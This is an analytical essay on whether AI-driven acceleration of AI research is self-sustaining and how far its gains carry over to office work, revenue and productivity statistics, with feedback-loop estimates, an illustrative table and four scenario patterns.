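Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported uplift that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points make research not quite twice as productive, so the acceleration is not self-sustaining. They add that the gain per point has been rising and that their calculation is very rough. The result is also sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. They cite another estimate, in which efficiency improves tenfold a year, that would lower the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration to about 7%, below the estimated 9% gain.

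Even below the threshold, the loop can speed up progress considerably. With a gain of 9% and a threshold of 15.4%, each improvement in algorithms leads to another about 0.58 times as large, and so on. Including the original improvement, the total is 1/(1 − 0.58), or 2.4 times the original. A doubling like the one METR estimates could therefore come from a loop that would fade if the company stopped adding people and chips.

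The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model gives a similar result. It simulates what would happen if AI took over all the research and only its research taste kept improving after that. In the median case, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, which would allow a very rapid rise to superintelligence.

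### From better research to general ability

The feedback loop requires only the ability to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this narrow capability and distinguish it from the broad capability that matters for the rest of the economy. Narrow capability can accelerate while broad capability does not. For example, if algorithms improve twice as fast as before but each improvement adds half as much to a model's legal ability, that ability improves no faster than it used to.

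The evidence on broad capability is mixed. In small experiments, between a fifth and a half of the gain from training on checkable tasks carried over to other checkable tasks. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly cover code and mathematics. But Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by similar amounts in nearly all families of occupations. The newest models in their study date from the third quarter of 2025, just before Anthropic's progress sped up, so the study shows that progress was broad before the acceleration but not whether the acceleration is broad too.

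People who expect research to come first can reply that automated researchers would work on transfer itself. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project names two especially plausible limits of current methods: models need far more data than people do, and they don't keep learning on the job. He expects AI to find ways around such limits soon after it starts to speed up research dramatically. Getting around them is possible in principle, since a lawyer acquires good judgement from a few decades of experience and a modest number of cases.

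But data from other occupations may still take time to collect. If an AI advises on a merger, it won't be clear within a week whether the merger was wise, however good the AI's algorithms are. Better algorithms could let a model learn from fewer such cases, and old records could supply many of the cases it needs. I expect AI to master law and medicine well before running a company, because courts and hospitals keep detailed records of how cases ended.

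### The case for broad automation

Erdil and Barnett expect the opposite order, with AI first taking over a large share of ordinary jobs, mainly because of growing computing power, and fully automating research only later. They suggest calling this a "general automation explosion".

Part of their case is that automating ordinary work should create far more economic value than automating research. They estimate that private and public research and development accounted for only about 20% of US labour productivity growth since 1988, while about half came from giving workers more and better equipment. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

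Erdil and Barnett also argue that research takes a much wider range of abilities than people assume. They reviewed 14 O*NET tasks of medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six, just one of which was among the five most important tasks. The rest involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing long studies. By the time AI can do all that, they argue, it will already have automated many more routine jobs.

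The economic figures are relevant to who will pay for AI, but they are a poor guide to how fast AI improves. Cotra's estimate implies that better algorithms account for between half and two-thirds of normal AI progress. Speeding up AI research could therefore make models improve much faster while adding almost nothing to GDP at first.

The list of tasks is also a poor guide to AI research, because AI researchers don't do tasks like handling tissue samples. AI companies have good reasons to automate their own research early. Researchers are expensive, failed attempts usually have minor consequences, no licensing rules require a human, and the companies have detailed records of how the work is done. Erdil and Barnett's point about agency and coordination is harder to answer, because AI researchers also have to manage long projects and work with one another.

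Events since 2025 weakly favour the view that AI will automate AI research before most other work. Models seem to have sped up work at Anthropic a good deal, while executives elsewhere report productivity gains of a few tenths of a percentage point a year. But Erdil and Barnett's prediction is about full automation, and AI companies still employ their researchers. The prediction would be wrong if a company no longer needed its researchers in 2027 while AI still couldn't do most office jobs.

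### Revenue from other occupations

Even if research comes first, other occupations help pay for it. Research needs chips, and companies buy them with revenue or with money from investors who expect revenue. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. It was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when Todd wrote in 2026.

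The revenue of frontier AI companies can't keep growing at its recent pace for long unless AI becomes useful in most occupations. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project put that revenue at about $20 billion and its growth at 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Coding tools alone can't bring in anything close to that, so AI would also have to do valuable work in law, medicine, retail and most other fields.

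Slower revenue growth would also slow research. If a company's compute grew by half in a year instead of tripling, Greenblatt's rule implies that this growth would raise research input by 20% instead of about 64%. Weak gains in other occupations could therefore delay superintelligence even if AI research itself did not depend on transfer.

How much this matters depends on timing. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, not customers, currently finance most of AI companies' spending. If AI can take over research in 2027, the chips companies have already ordered may be enough. If that takes until the mid-2030s, investors will probably want to see large revenues from other occupations long before then.

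### An illustration of carry-over

A simple calculation shows how much the pace in other occupations depends on transfer. It is an illustration, not a forecast. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, the best models' success on written office tasks that take 90 minutes rose from about 60% to 70% in the 15 months to the third quarter of 2025. That is a rise of 0.35 in log-odds a year. (Their fitted curve gives 0.41, which would bring the dates below forward by between two and eleven months.)

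Going from 70% to 95% takes another 2.1 in log-odds. Suppose the pace of AI research doubled in late 2025, and a share c of the extra pace carries over to office tasks. The number of years needed is then

2.1 / (0.35 × (1 + c))

The last column of the table assumes instead that the pace of research starts at its old level in late 2025 and doubles every year.

| Share that carries over | Success in late 2026, pace doubled once | 95% success, pace doubled once | 95% success, pace doubling every year |
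|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 2031 | 2031 |
| A tenth | 79% | 2031 | 2029 |
| Half | 82% | 2029 | 2028 |
| All | 85% | 2028 | 2028 |

If research speeds up only once, the amount of transfer changes the date of superintelligence by up to three years. If research keeps accelerating, a little transfer has nearly the same effect as a lot. Transferring even a tenth of the gains brings the date forward by about two years, and the dates for half and full transfer are only six months apart. The argument for research first therefore requires continued acceleration and some transfer, but not strong transfer.

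The 95% refers to at least minimally sufficient answers on short written briefs, a standard far below superintelligence. The calculation assumes that log-odds keep rising steadily near the top of the scale, but the last few failures may be the hardest to remove.

Researchers could already begin to test whether the acceleration in research has reached office work. A few hundred new ratings of today's best models on the same briefs could distinguish 78% from 85%, though the old trend also has a margin of error. A result near 78% would suggest that the acceleration had not yet reached office work.

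### Four patterns

The arguments so far fit four broad patterns. The fourth is mainly about the economy, so it could occur together with either the second or the third.

| Pattern | Expected pace | Evidence for | Evidence against | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains confined to checkable work | Fast in code and mathematics; superintelligence has to wait for new methods | The measures that accelerated mostly cover code and mathematics | Models also improved at written office tasks and at rating arguments | Models match experts in blind tests on judgement tasks that nobody trained them on |
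| Research first, the rest soon after | Superintelligence possible within a few years, with little warning from other occupations | Anthropic's models seem to be improving twice as fast as before | Weak research taste; feedback probably below the self-sustaining threshold | AI replaces researchers, but two years later still trails experts in most other fields |
| Broad gains in step | Steady progress; most short written tasks by about 2030, superintelligence later | Newer models improved by similar amounts across job families | Benchmarks imply far longer tasks than AI completes in real research | AI falls further behind on judgement tasks for two years or more |
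| Broad ability, slow adoption | Ability rises quickly, economic output slowly | Most firms use AI little, and review holds up some of those that use it more | Models fell short on Epoch AI's own assignments, where adoption played no part | Firms that use AI heavily and have removed their bottlenecks still gain little |

Today's evidence hardly distinguishes the first two patterns. In both, AI is far ahead in code and mathematics, AI research speeds up, and most other occupations see little change. The patterns differ only in whether faster research eventually starts to improve models at judgement tasks. The observation that would rule out the second pattern comes very late, after AI has replaced human researchers.

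An earlier sign would be a change in the trend for judgement tasks. If the length of judgement tasks that AI can do began to double every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues found for checkable tasks, AI's gains would be much less likely to stay confined to checkable work. If that didn't happen while research at AI companies kept accelerating, the case for rapid transfer would weaken each year.

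### Why weak productivity statistics don't settle it

National statistics can't measure the acceleration of AI research, because the field employs too few people. If 10,000 researchers in the US each became ten times as productive, that would be equivalent to adding 90,000 workers, less than 0.1% of the country's workforce. The best models may also affect their developers' research months before anyone else can use them.

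Economic statistics are also a poor measure of AI's ability at ordinary work, because they also depend on how much firms use AI and how much of the time saved becomes extra output. Suppose AI could halve the time needed for 20% of all work last year and can do so for 40% this year. In both years, firms use it for a tenth of that work, and a quarter of the time saved becomes extra output. Output is then 0.20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.25%, higher than it would be without AI in the first year, and 0.5% higher in the second. AI can help with twice as much work, but this adds only another quarter of a percentage point to output, which would be very hard to detect among the other causes of growth.

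AI use may stay low for reasons that have little to do with the AI models themselves. Mertens and colleagues point out that giving a model all the information it needs may be difficult, expensive or illegal in a real firm, and that the cost of fitting AI into existing systems may deter small firms in particular. In the economic model of Imas and colleagues, employment doesn't change until AI's coordination reaches a certain level.

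Small measured productivity gains are better evidence against the claim that current models could already replace most office workers cheaply. A firm that could cut its wage bill in half would have a strong reason to try, and its competitors would soon have to follow. If models kept improving on tests for several more years and even the firms most eager to use them gained little, the most likely explanation would be that the tests leave out something important about the work.
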